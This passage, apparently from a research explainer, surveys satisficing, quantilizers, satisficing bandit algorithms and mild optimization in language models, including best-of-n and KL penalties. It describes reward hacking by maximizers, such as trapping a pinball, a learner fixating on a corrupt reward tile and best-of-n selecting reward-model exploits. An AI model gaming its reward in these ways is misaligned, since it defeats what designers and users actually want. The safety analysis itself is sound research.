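With several measures, a feasibility set can have so many corners that calculating it exactly is impractical. The planner approximates it with a simplex, which is a line segment for one measure, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner shows the expected totals of one reference policy, a fixed rule for choosing actions. Every point in the simplex is feasible because the planner can mix the reference policies.

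The simplex may leave out some feasible totals, so the planner needs reference policies whose simplex overlaps the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the aspiration is feasible.

At each step, the planner picks one candidate action freely from all those available, and one in the direction of each corner as a counterweight. It shifts the aspiration to fit each candidate, shrinking it if necessary. It then chooses the mixture that gives the free candidate the highest probability while keeping the average acceptable. In the one-measure example, if *b* is the free candidate, *a* is the counterweight and each gets half the probability. A third action with a feasible range of 3 to 9 could meet the aspiration of 4 to 6 without a counterweight, so the planner could take it every time.

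Once the planner has its reference policies, the computation needed to prepare a run grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The computation for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, if the aspiration set is a simplex, at most with the fourth power of the number of measures. There is no proven limit on how long it takes to find the reference policies. In simulated worlds with one to eight measures, the average number of attempts was always below 2*d* + 1, where *d* is the number of measures, or fewer than 17 on average with eight measures. An earlier learning method for goals of this kind seems to need up to about 1/ε² rounds of learning for an error below ε, or around 10,000 for an error of 0.01.

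### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Since many actions can meet the aspiration, the planner can use other criteria to choose its free candidate. Dima and colleagues suggest several:

- **Low variance.** The planner prefers actions that make the totals more predictable, so that single runs stay closer to the average.
- **Familiar behaviour.** It prefers actions close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. It can measure the difference by KL divergence.
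- **Low disordering potential.** It avoids states from which it could make the world very unpredictable, through a malfunction or on purpose.

If the outcome of every action is certain, the disordering potential of a state is the natural logarithm of the number of possible continuations from it. A state with 1,000 possible continuations scores 6.9, and one with 10 scores 2.3. This criterion could keep an agent away from positions where a fault would have wide effects. But it measures only how varied the possible futures are, not how bad they are, so an action that locked the world into a single disastrous course would get the best possible score, 0.

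The safety criteria are proxies too, so Dima and colleagues advise against optimizing them fully. They propose adding up each action's penalties and choosing an action at random, with probability proportional to e^(−β × total penalty). If β is 1, an action with a total penalty of 1 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a total penalty of 3. They consider the randomness itself a safety measure, because a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Quantilizers rely on a similar idea.

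The paper describes these criteria but doesn't test whether they make an agent safer. Its demonstration of the planner uses a five-by-five grid, two measures and ten steps. The method also requires a world that has a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one, although including the time in the state can satisfy the second condition. More importantly, the planner needs a model that gives the probability of every outcome, and the guarantee no longer holds if that model is wrong. Preliminary experiments with one measure suggest that an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error instead.

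### Learning which options are good enough

Researchers usually study learning by trial and error in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. A learner faces several slot machines, or arms, each with an unknown average reward, and pulls one at a time. It has to balance trying arms it knows little about against using those that have given high rewards.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study satisficing regret instead:

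satisficing regret = Σ max(*S* − average reward of the chosen arm, 0), summed over all pulls,

where *S* is the threshold. If *S* is 0.55, each pull of an arm that averages 0.5 adds 0.05. A pull of an arm that averages 0.6 adds nothing, and its surplus can't make up for earlier shortfalls.

A standard maximizing algorithm never stops checking the arms that look worse, because one of them might be the best. It checks them less and less often, but its satisficing regret still grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls. A satisficer can stop checking once it has a good enough arm. The algorithm Simple-Sat pulls each arm once and then follows two rules:

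1. If any arm's average so far is at least *S*, pull the arm with the highest average.
2. Otherwise, pull an arm at random.

If the best arm's true average is above *S*, the total satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues. For each unacceptable arm, the limit increases by

*g* + 2/*g* + 2*g*/*h*²,

where *g* is how far that arm falls below the threshold and *h* is how far the best arm exceeds it. With arms that average 0.6 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.55, both gaps are 0.05 and the limit is about 80. That is equivalent to about 1,600 pulls of the worse arm, whether the learner makes ten thousand pulls or ten billion.

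Reverdy and colleagues showed that regret can stay bounded if the learner tolerates some doubt about whether its arm is acceptable. They also claimed, wrongly, that regret must grow logarithmically without this tolerance. Michel and colleagues traced the error to a result about learners that must find every arm above the threshold, whereas a satisficer needs only one.

Simple-Sat does badly if no arm reaches the threshold, because it keeps choosing at random. Sat-UCB, a second algorithm, rules out an arm once even an optimistic estimate of its reward is below *S*. If it has ruled out every arm, it behaves like a standard maximizer, and its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically. Sat-UCB's more cautious rule raises the limit in our example from 80 to 180.

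Michel and colleagues tested Sat-UCB on 20 arms, four of which were acceptable. Its satisficing regret levelled off, while the standard algorithms' kept growing. When no arm met the threshold, Sat-UCB usually did slightly worse than the standard algorithm.

These results are about how much exploration a learner needs, and they still let it pick the best arm. Simple-Sat even picks the acceptable arm with the highest average. Sat-UCB's guarantee holds no matter which arm it picks from those that currently look acceptable, so a developer could use that freedom as the planner does and have it choose the safest one.

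### Larger problems and changing worlds

The limit for Simple-Sat is very high if some arm falls just short of the threshold. An arm that misses by 0.001 adds at least 2,000. When a shop can set any price, for example, some prices will miss the threshold by even less. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this problem with a method called SELECT, which works in rounds:

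1. Run a standard learning algorithm for a while and pick one of its choices at random.
2. Pull that arm a set number of times.
3. Keep pulling it until a cautious estimate of its average falls below the threshold, then start a longer round.

The limit now depends on how far the best arm exceeds the threshold, and arms that narrowly miss the threshold no longer affect it. With a fixed list of arms, doubling that distance roughly halves the limit, so an agent can learn to meet a modest threshold with less regret. But low average regret doesn't rule out rare runs with very large losses. Feng and colleagues prove that SELECT can have such runs, and that a modified version makes them much rarer while adding only a constant amount of regret.

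*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends satisficing regret to learners with limited resources. Other work extends it to problems in which actions change the state of the world. A learner could treat each policy as a separate arm, but ten states with two actions each already give 1,024 policies. In 2025 Hajiabolhassan and Ortner found a way to keep satisficing regret bounded in these problems.

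All of this assumes that the arms' averages stay the same. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that if the averages can change even once, at a time the learner doesn't know, no algorithm can guarantee bounded regret in general. The best achievable regret grows in proportion to *L* log *T*, where *L* is the number of stable periods and *T* is the number of pulls.

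A satisficer in a changing world has to decide whether a run of poor rewards is bad luck or a decline. If it reacts quickly, it will often abandon a good arm for no reason, but if it waits for strong evidence, it loses more when the arm has got worse. Regret can still stay bounded in the special case where one arm is always above the threshold and no acceptable arm ever becomes unacceptable. A learner that knew when the changes would happen could start again after each one, and its regret would depend only on the number of changes.

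Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from a thousand pulls to a million only doubles the logarithm. But a satisficer in a changing world can't settle on one arm and stop monitoring the rewards.

### Exploring only when dissatisfied

Risk-sensitive Satisficing, or RS, builds the aspiration level into how the learner values each arm:

value = share of past pulls × (average reward so far − aspiration level).

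The learner always pulls the arm with the highest value. Suppose two arms have averaged 0.6 and 0.5, and the better one has received 80% of the pulls.

| Aspiration level | Value of the 0.6 arm | Value of the 0.5 arm | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 | The 0.5 arm |
| 0.55 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01 | The 0.6 arm |

At 0.7, neither arm is good enough, so the learner explores the one it has tried less. At 0.55, it stays with the arm that is good enough.

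When both arms are acceptable, RS can choose the worse one. If the aspiration level is 0.4 and 80% of the pulls went to the 0.5 arm, that arm's RS value is 0.08 and the better arm's is 0.04. The learner therefore stays with the familiar arm, whereas Simple-Sat would not.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) proves that if an acceptable arm exists, RS eventually pulls only acceptable arms. RS ranks the arms the same way if we calculate each arm's value using its number of pulls instead of its share of pulls. Calculated this way, the value of an arm below the aspiration level falls on average with each pull, so the arm can't stay ranked first forever.

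They also argue that even ordinary regret stays bounded if the aspiration level is midway between the best and second-best arms. They acknowledge in a footnote that the proof uses approximations, but regret stayed below the calculated limit in their simulations. With the right level, RS also beat several standard algorithms in a test with 100 arms. However, setting that level requires knowing roughly how good the best two arms are, and only the best arm then meets it, so the learner is maximizing with the help of prior information.

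The same is largely true of later tests. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) combined RS with a neural network so that it could take the current situation into account. This version had lower regret than the alternatives on artificial data and on sensor readings from a space shuttle. But ordinary regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best result, so these tests show that RS can maximize efficiently, not that it stops looking for better results once it has one that is good enough.

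Tamatsukuri and Takahashi even suggest using satisficers to find the maximum. A developer could give each of several agents a higher aspiration level than the last. If one succeeds at 0.7 and the next fails at 0.8, the best possible result must lie between those levels, and another round can narrow the range.

### When the aspiration is out of reach

A November 2026 paper, *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, rewrites the RS rule as an estimate of each arm's reward:

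estimate = (1 − share) × aspiration level + share × average so far.

The learner assumes that every arm meets the aspiration level until it has used a large enough share of its pulls on that arm to learn otherwise. In the example with a level of 0.7, it estimates 0.62 for the 0.6 arm and 0.66 for the 0.5 arm, so it tries the 0.5 arm. If it stops pulling an arm, that arm's share shrinks and its estimate drifts back towards the aspiration level, even though the learner keeps all its data.

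If the level is unattainable, the learner's pulls approach a balance in which each arm's share of the pulls is inversely proportional to how far it falls short of the level. At a level of 0.7, the learner would pull the 0.6 arm two-thirds of the time and the 0.5 arm one-third. At a level of 1.0, the split would be five-ninths to four-ninths. Raising an unattainable level therefore makes the learner choose more evenly between the arms, without improving its results.

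The paper simulated this with eight arms with random payout probabilities. With the level fixed at 1.0, regret grew linearly. A second version lowered the level as evidence accumulated, as people tend to when they keep falling short. Suppose the level starts at 1.0 and the two arms in our example keep their averages. After the learner has pulled the 0.5 arm 20 times, the adjusted level is about 0.80, and after 100 pulls it is about 0.61. In the simulations, this version had much lower regret than the fixed one and lower regret than a variant of Sat-UCB. There is no proof that it always works, and the simulations covered only arms that pay 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.

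The adjusted level always stays above the average of the arm that looks best, and approaches that average as evidence accumulates, so the learner eventually favours the best arm it can find, much as a maximizer would. Sat-UCB also starts maximizing when it classifies its threshold as unreachable, and SELECT in effect keeps running the standard learning algorithm. A developer who wants such an agent to stop short of the maximum has to choose a level it can reach. Dima and colleagues' planner can check whether a level is reachable before it acts, but a learner has to find out by trying.

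## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

Like the aspiration-based planner, a quantilizer picks at random among good actions to reduce the risk of harm. It also has a provable limit on that risk, which comes from its base distribution, a distribution over actions that its designers trust to be fairly safe. The base distribution could describe, for example, how people act when given the same task. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in online posts in 2015 and in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

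### How a quantilizer chooses

A *q*-quantilizer, where *q* is a fraction such as 0.1, follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by estimated utility.
2. Keep the best ones, up to a total of *q* of the base distribution's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to answer complaints, and uses the habits of its human staff as the base distribution.

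| Response | Staff | Estimated utility | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 50% | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Send a voucher | 30% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Give a refund | 15% | 7 | 75% | 50% |
| Give a refund and a gift | 5% | 9 | 25% | 50% |

In the last column, only a third of the refunds fit into the top 10%, so refunds and gifts are equally likely. If *q* is 1, the system copies the staff. If *q* is 0.05 or less, it always sends the gift, which is the best action the staff ever take. The system never takes an action that the staff wouldn't, however high its estimated utility.

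MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, calls quantilizing a formalization of satisficing. Satisficing alone doesn't specify which acceptable option an agent takes. An agent that accepts any response worth at least 7 could send the gift every time, as a maximizer would. A quantilizer has to choose each acceptable response in proportion to how often the staff would choose it.

A satisficer that follows this extra rule is a quantilizer, and its *q* is the share of ordinary actions that meet its aspiration level. With a level of 7, *q* is 0.2. If only one ordinary action in a thousand met the level, *q* would be 0.001. Developers usually fix *q* instead, and then the threshold depends on the base distribution. A quantilizer with a fixed *q* always selects an action, even if the top fraction of ordinary actions isn't good enough.

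### The limit on hidden costs

Suppose each action *a* causes an unknown, non-negative amount of harm *c*(*a*) that the estimated utility leaves out. Let *D*(*a*) be the action's probability in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer.

An action that lies wholly in the top fraction has *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, because the quantilizer scales up all the probabilities it keeps by the same factor. An action below the top fraction has *Q*(*a*) = 0, and one on the boundary falls in between. So for every action,

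*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The factor is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Take 1,000 equally likely actions. The one with the highest estimated utility has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the others have none.

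| Way of choosing | Chance of the harmful action | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 1,000 |

This is the worst case for the quantilizer, and it reaches the limit exactly. If the harmful action ranked outside the top 100, the quantilizer would never take it.

The result holds whichever actions have hidden costs, so it covers dangers nobody has thought of, including the danger that the system hands its task to a maximizer. But it only limits how much worse the system can be than the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one as often as every 10,000 decisions.

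Other ways of keeping a system close to ordinary behaviour can allow much larger increases in the probability of rare actions than a quantilizer does. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) works this out for the chi-squared divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. If the divergence may be at most ε, an action's probability can rise from δ to about δ + √(εδ). With a limit of 1, a one-in-a-million action can become a one-in-a-thousand action. The same limit on the KL divergence would let the action's probability reach about 9.5%, while a 0.1-quantilizer would raise it to at most one in 100,000.

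### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any selection rule that guarantees, whatever the hidden costs are, an expected hidden cost of at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose a rule takes some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If all the hidden cost is in that action, the rule breaks the limit. So a rule that is safe for every possible cost can't give any action *a* a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*. Second, the rule that gets the most utility under these caps is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

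The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about where the hidden costs are. If they know more, they can do better. In the example with 1,000 actions, someone who knew that the highest score was suspicious could drop that action and maximize over the rest.

The theorem also doesn't determine which *q* to use. Suppose estimated utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 20 over the base distribution, whose average hidden cost is 2.

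| *q* | Average estimated utility | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.45 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 19.9 | 200 | −180.1 |

The best guarantee comes from a *q* of about 0.45, which is barely selective. If the average hidden harm were 0.1, the best *q* would be 0.1, with a guarantee of 18. If the average harm were 10 or more, the system should copy people. Choosing *q* well therefore requires a rough idea of how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does.

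*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a penalty, which is a softer limit. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy. But if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to a distribution of policies chosen without the proxy, the agent can use the proxy to improve on those policies. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

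### When the hidden part can be good

So far the estimated utility could be too high but never too low. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, dropped that assumption by writing the true reward of an action as

true reward = *U*(*a*) + *I*(*a*),

where *U* is the reward the designer wrote down and *I* is everything the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and *I* averages at least −*k* over them. In other words, the designer may forget to mention something, but the demonstrators mostly get it right.

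If *I* can never exceed a ceiling *c*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee:

expected true reward ≥ expected *U* under the quantilizer − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*.

Setting *c* = 0 gives the formula used for the last table. Each unit added to the ceiling lowers a 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee by 9. The theorem also rules out the popular alternative of adding a bonus to the reward for resembling the demonstrations and then taking the single best action. That action may be one people almost never take, and its hidden cost can be enormous.

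If *I* can't fall below −*c* but has no upper limit, a quantilizer is never the best choice. A maximizer guarantees at least the highest *U* minus *c*, and an imitator guarantees at least the average *U* of the demonstrations minus *k*. No rule can guarantee more than the better of these two. In the example with utilities from 0 to 20, if no action has a hidden cost above 5, a maximizer guarantees 15 and an imitator 8. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 14, because it has a lower estimated utility than the maximizer and the same worst-case hidden cost.

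If *I* has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose each action in the lower-scoring half of ordinary actions has a hidden benefit of 1,000, and each in the higher-scoring half has a hidden cost of 1,000. These cancel out on average for people, who take actions from both halves, but a 0.5-quantilizer takes actions only from the higher-scoring half and loses 1,000 every time. The example works with any larger number in place of 1,000, so the loss has no limit.

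This can happen in ordinary settings. A hospital might score schedules by how many patients doctors see per hour. Human schedulers often leave gaps, which lower the score but let doctors deal with emergencies. The top tenth of schedules may have no gaps, so a quantilizer choosing among them would remove a benefit that the score doesn't count. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper already showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

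The ceiling is a reasonable assumption for a narrow task whose best possible result is well understood, such as assembling a machine part. It is much less reasonable for a system that makes decisions across a whole economy, where an ordinary choice can have large good or bad effects.

### Tests in simple games

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but researchers have built small versions of it.

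Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compared a quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard learning method, on a grid of tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles that gave a reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile that appeared to give 1 but really gave nothing, and empty tiles that gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward, but its true reward was much higher and varied more between runs. This is what we would expect from an agent that picks a high-scoring tile at random, since it would pick a goal tile four times out of five when there are four of them, but only half the time when there is one.

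In that grid, the agent had several good options and only one trap. Carey tried quantilizers on three harder tasks, with people's play as the base distribution:

| Task | What the agent was rewarded for | What the designer wanted | Recorded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Leaning forward at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
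| Video Pinball | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball | 380 |

In pinball, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey assumed that the designer disliked this trick.

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the recorded attempts with the highest stated reward. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the attempts and with an agent trained to maximize the stated reward.

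The maximizers failed at all three tasks. The one in Mountain Car parked on the right-hand hill, the one in Hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the one in Video Pinball trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with a *q* of 0.01 also did much better than the imitator, and those with a larger *q* did about as well as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed only the maximizers on all three.

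The theory doesn't predict this pattern. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the hidden reward has a ceiling, so it is the only one where a quantilizer has a guarantee. Hopper has no guarantee, but people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the attempts with the highest stated reward were better ones. The amount of data may matter too. A *q* of 0.01 leaves about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to train a network on. A network that imitates imperfectly can also do things that none of its demonstrators did, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

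### Finding a safe base distribution

The guarantee means little if the base distribution is dangerous, and nobody knows how to specify a safe one by hand. The usual suggestion is to train a model to predict what people would do and use its predictions as the base distribution.

A quantilizer can add almost nothing if its predictor of human behavior is very good. If the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to a particular person's next action, a 0.1-quantilizer will take that action at least 99% of the time. A worse predictor allows more variety, but the extra variety comes from its errors rather than from anything people do. One possible solution is to vary the person's initial idea and predict what they would do after each one. This could produce better plans because people often fail to carry out a good plan only because it didn't occur to them.

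*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers developers asking a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a task. The model might instead write as someone who only thinks they are good. Asking for an unusually capable person makes the results more useful but also more dangerous. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose invention has a terrible, unforeseen side effect.

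A reader of Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant for cases where the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much selection. That describes the theorem fairly, but developers still have to establish that the base distribution is safe. Another reader pointed out that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, only the base distribution's *average* hidden cost has to be low, but rare disasters can dominate that average without anyone noticing. For example, an action that people take once in a billion decisions, with a hidden cost of a trillion, adds 1,000 to the average, yet a developer who checked a million decisions would almost certainly never see it.

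Developers could avoid modelling people by giving more probability to actions with small side effects. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of another proxy, their measure of side effects.

### Many small choices

The 1/*q* limit applies to one choice. An agent that quantilizes each step of a plan separately can make each step up to 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution. A plan with *T* steps can therefore become up to

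(1/*q*)^*T*

times as likely. With a *q* of 0.1, six steps are enough for a factor of a million.

Suppose a trading system decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records these decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Even if the decisions form a harmful program, each one is at most twice as likely as under the coin toss. But a million coin tosses would practically never produce that program.

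A more realistic example is someone who buys every ingredient of a poison in separate, ordinary purchases. The limit stays at 1/*q* even for step-by-step quantilizing if the total harm is the sum of the harms each step does on its own, but it fails when the harm comes from combining the steps.

An agent can keep the limit on expected harm from multiplying with each step by quantilizing complete plans, but this greatly reduces how much it can improve on people. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top 10% at each step raises the total score by about 175 on average, but limits expected harm only to 10¹⁰⁰ times that of human plans. Choosing from the top 10% of complete plans lowers that limit to 10 times, but raises the score by only about 17.5.

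A compromise is possible if the agent moves between a limited number of states and each state adds its own hidden amount of harm. The agent then limits how often it visits each state, relative to a reference policy, rather than the probability of every sequence of actions. A computer can find the best such policy efficiently. However, the designers must describe the states in enough detail. If "has bought all the ingredients" isn't a separate state, the agent can't account for its danger.

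### When the top scores are all bad

A quantilizer can also stay within its limit and still do something harmful every time. Suppose that the 100 best-scoring actions out of 1,000 all involve cheating, which does 50 units of hidden harm, and that the base distribution's average is 5 units. A 0.1-quantilizer always cheats, so it does 50 units of hidden harm, ten times the base distribution's average and the most the theorem allows.

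A larger *q* would let in some honest actions, but also more mediocre ones. If honest actions can score fairly well, some *q* in between may work. If only cheating scores well, no *q* will help, because the proxy itself is bad. Designers can reduce the danger by choosing a goal with at least one safe and easy way to reach the top score. For instance, they could ask for one paperclip, give no credit for more, and put wire and a suitable tool within reach. Many similar plans would then probably be just as safe and score just as well.

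*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimizing a proxy depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the true goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the proxy can make the true result worse. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, and a quantilizer with a small *q* picks from the actions with those scores.

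This suggests also removing the top of the ranking and choosing, for example, from actions in the top 10% but not the top 1%. In the earlier example, that would completely avoid the one harmful action at the top. Taylor's theorem doesn't support this change, because it assumes that the hidden cost could be anywhere in the ranking. Under that assumption, removing the top 1% lowers the expected utility and raises the cost limit from 10 to about 11. But if designers have reason to think that the proxy gets worse towards the extremes, removing the top can be better.

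### Is the extra selection worth it?

A developer who already has a model that produces safe, human-like actions could just use that model. Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to it. Any gain in power comes from choosing actions that the model is less likely to produce, and the safety guarantee is weakest for those actions.

The gain also takes a lot of computing power. The simplest way to build an approximate quantilizer is to draw about 1/*q* actions from the model and keep the best. If scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1-quantilizer scores about 1.75 standard deviations above the model's average, and a 0.001-quantilizer about 3.4. Drawing a hundred times as many actions therefore less than doubles the gain, while raising the limit on hidden harm from 10 times the base level to 1,000 times. Jermyn thinks a larger model trained for longer would probably be a better use of the computing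 power.

The replies to the post don't dispute this trade-off. One says that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than systems that aren't based on a generative model, not safer than the model itself. The same reply suggests that developers could train a second model on the selected actions, so that they need to do the selection only once. Another suggests repeatedly training a model on its own better results, so that its typical results gradually improve. Jermyn wasn't reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. Each round of training would also create a new base distribution and could multiply the hidden cost again, as in step-by-step quantilizing.

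### Is it just a maximizer with short plans?

One last objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that may only use plans with a short description. A maximizer limited to about *n* bits could number a long list of randomly generated plans and name the first one in the top fraction 2⁻*ⁿ*. On average, one plan in 2*ⁿ* is that good, so its number will usually be about 2*ⁿ*, which takes roughly *n* bits to write. The short-plan maximizer therefore does about as well as a quantilizer with a *q* of 2⁻*ⁿ*. Conversely, if the base distribution generates plans at random and favours short ones, any plan of *n* bits has a probability of roughly 2⁻*ⁿ*, so such a quantilizer can do about as well as the best short plan. A 0.001-quantilizer corresponds to about ten bits. Critics conclude that if limiting an AI system's output to a few bits isn't a good safety measure, neither is quantilizing.

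The argument shows that a quantilizer and a short-plan maximizer reach similar scores, but the quantilizer's guarantee is about hidden harm, which may still differ. The argument also relies on a base distribution of randomly generated plans, which nobody has reason to trust. With human behaviour as the base distribution, the two systems can act very differently. "Sell everything" takes only a few bits to write, so a short-plan maximizer will sell everything whenever that plan has the highest score. If human traders do this once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer will do it at most once in a thousand.

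## How does mild optimization work in trained language models?

Quantilizers are part of a wider research aim that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing it to an extreme. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, 2016) includes it among eight research areas. In Yudkowsky's example, a mild optimizer told to paint one car pink paints the car and then stops.

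Mild optimization requires both a bounded goal and a limit on the effort spent making success more certain. Without that limit, a system that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise might still paint a spare car or guard the first one, for the same reason that step-shaped values don't stop a maximizer.

Developers of language models already limit optimization, mostly to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward model. They can choose among a small number of outputs, or penalize the language model for diverging from its initial version.

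### Choosing the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. An output can win only if the model draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in *n* tries is at most *n* times the chance of drawing it in one. So for every output *y*,

P(best-of-n returns *y*) ≤ *n* × P(the model returns *y*).

A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* has the same limit.

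Best-of-10 picks slightly lower-scoring outputs on average than a 0.1-quantilizer. An output's rank, between 0 and 1, is the share of the model's outputs that score lower. Best-of-*n* picks the highest-scoring of *n* draws, so its choice ranks below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The average rank of its choice is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1). For best-of-10 that is 10/11, or about the 91st percentile. A 0.1-quantilizer picks evenly from the top tenth, so it averages the 95th.

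Best-of-10 does worse because it makes outputs ten times as likely only at the very top of the ranking. At the 90th percentile, an output is only about 3.9 times as likely as before, and 35% of choices come from below that point. Averaging the 95th percentile would take 19 draws, which would raise the limit on hidden harm from 10 times to 19 times.

A developer can get closer to a quantilizer by drawing 100 outputs and picking one of the ten best at random. The chosen output averages about the 94.6th percentile. The limit is still 10, because there are ten times as many draws but each has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection. If the developer always picks from the top tenth, drawing more outputs brings the method closer to a quantilizer without raising the limit, whereas every extra draw in best-of-n raises it.

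The quantilizer's advantage depends on measuring change by how much more likely any single output becomes. Measured by KL divergence, best-of-10 stays closer to the original model, at 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) compared with 2.3 for the 0.1-quantilizer. A quantilizer that moves only 1.4 nats has a *q* of about 0.25 and averages the 88th percentile, which is worse than best-of-10.

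### When more draws make the result worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, best-of-n falls short of the best possible result by at least

*c* × min(1, √(*n*ε²)),

where *c* is a constant and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's outputs. The proof uses a bad response that the reward model overrates. Suppose a model gives such a response once in 100 tries. It is worth 0.5 less than the best response but scores slightly higher. The reward model makes no other mistakes, so its average squared error is only about 0.0025. Best-of-10 draws the bad response about 10% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. Best-of-100 draws it 63% of the time and loses about 0.32.

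More draws also find better responses, so quality often rises before it falls. Suppose a response's quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% are exploits with a quality of 0.

| Draws | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 36 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 |

Nine or ten draws work best. A 0.1-quantilizer does slightly better, averaging 85, because it spreads its choices evenly over the top tenth.

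*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out when selecting too hard on a flawed reward must lower quality. It presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting, such as the number of draws, and Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. In its experiments, this kind of hedging did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. Finding the best setting still requires some evidence of true quality, because the flawed reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

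### A KL penalty sets no fixed limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes

E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π, π₀),

where *r* is the reward, π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and β sets the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, the developer can't gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. This means that *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the same exponential form as in SITAlign,

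π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

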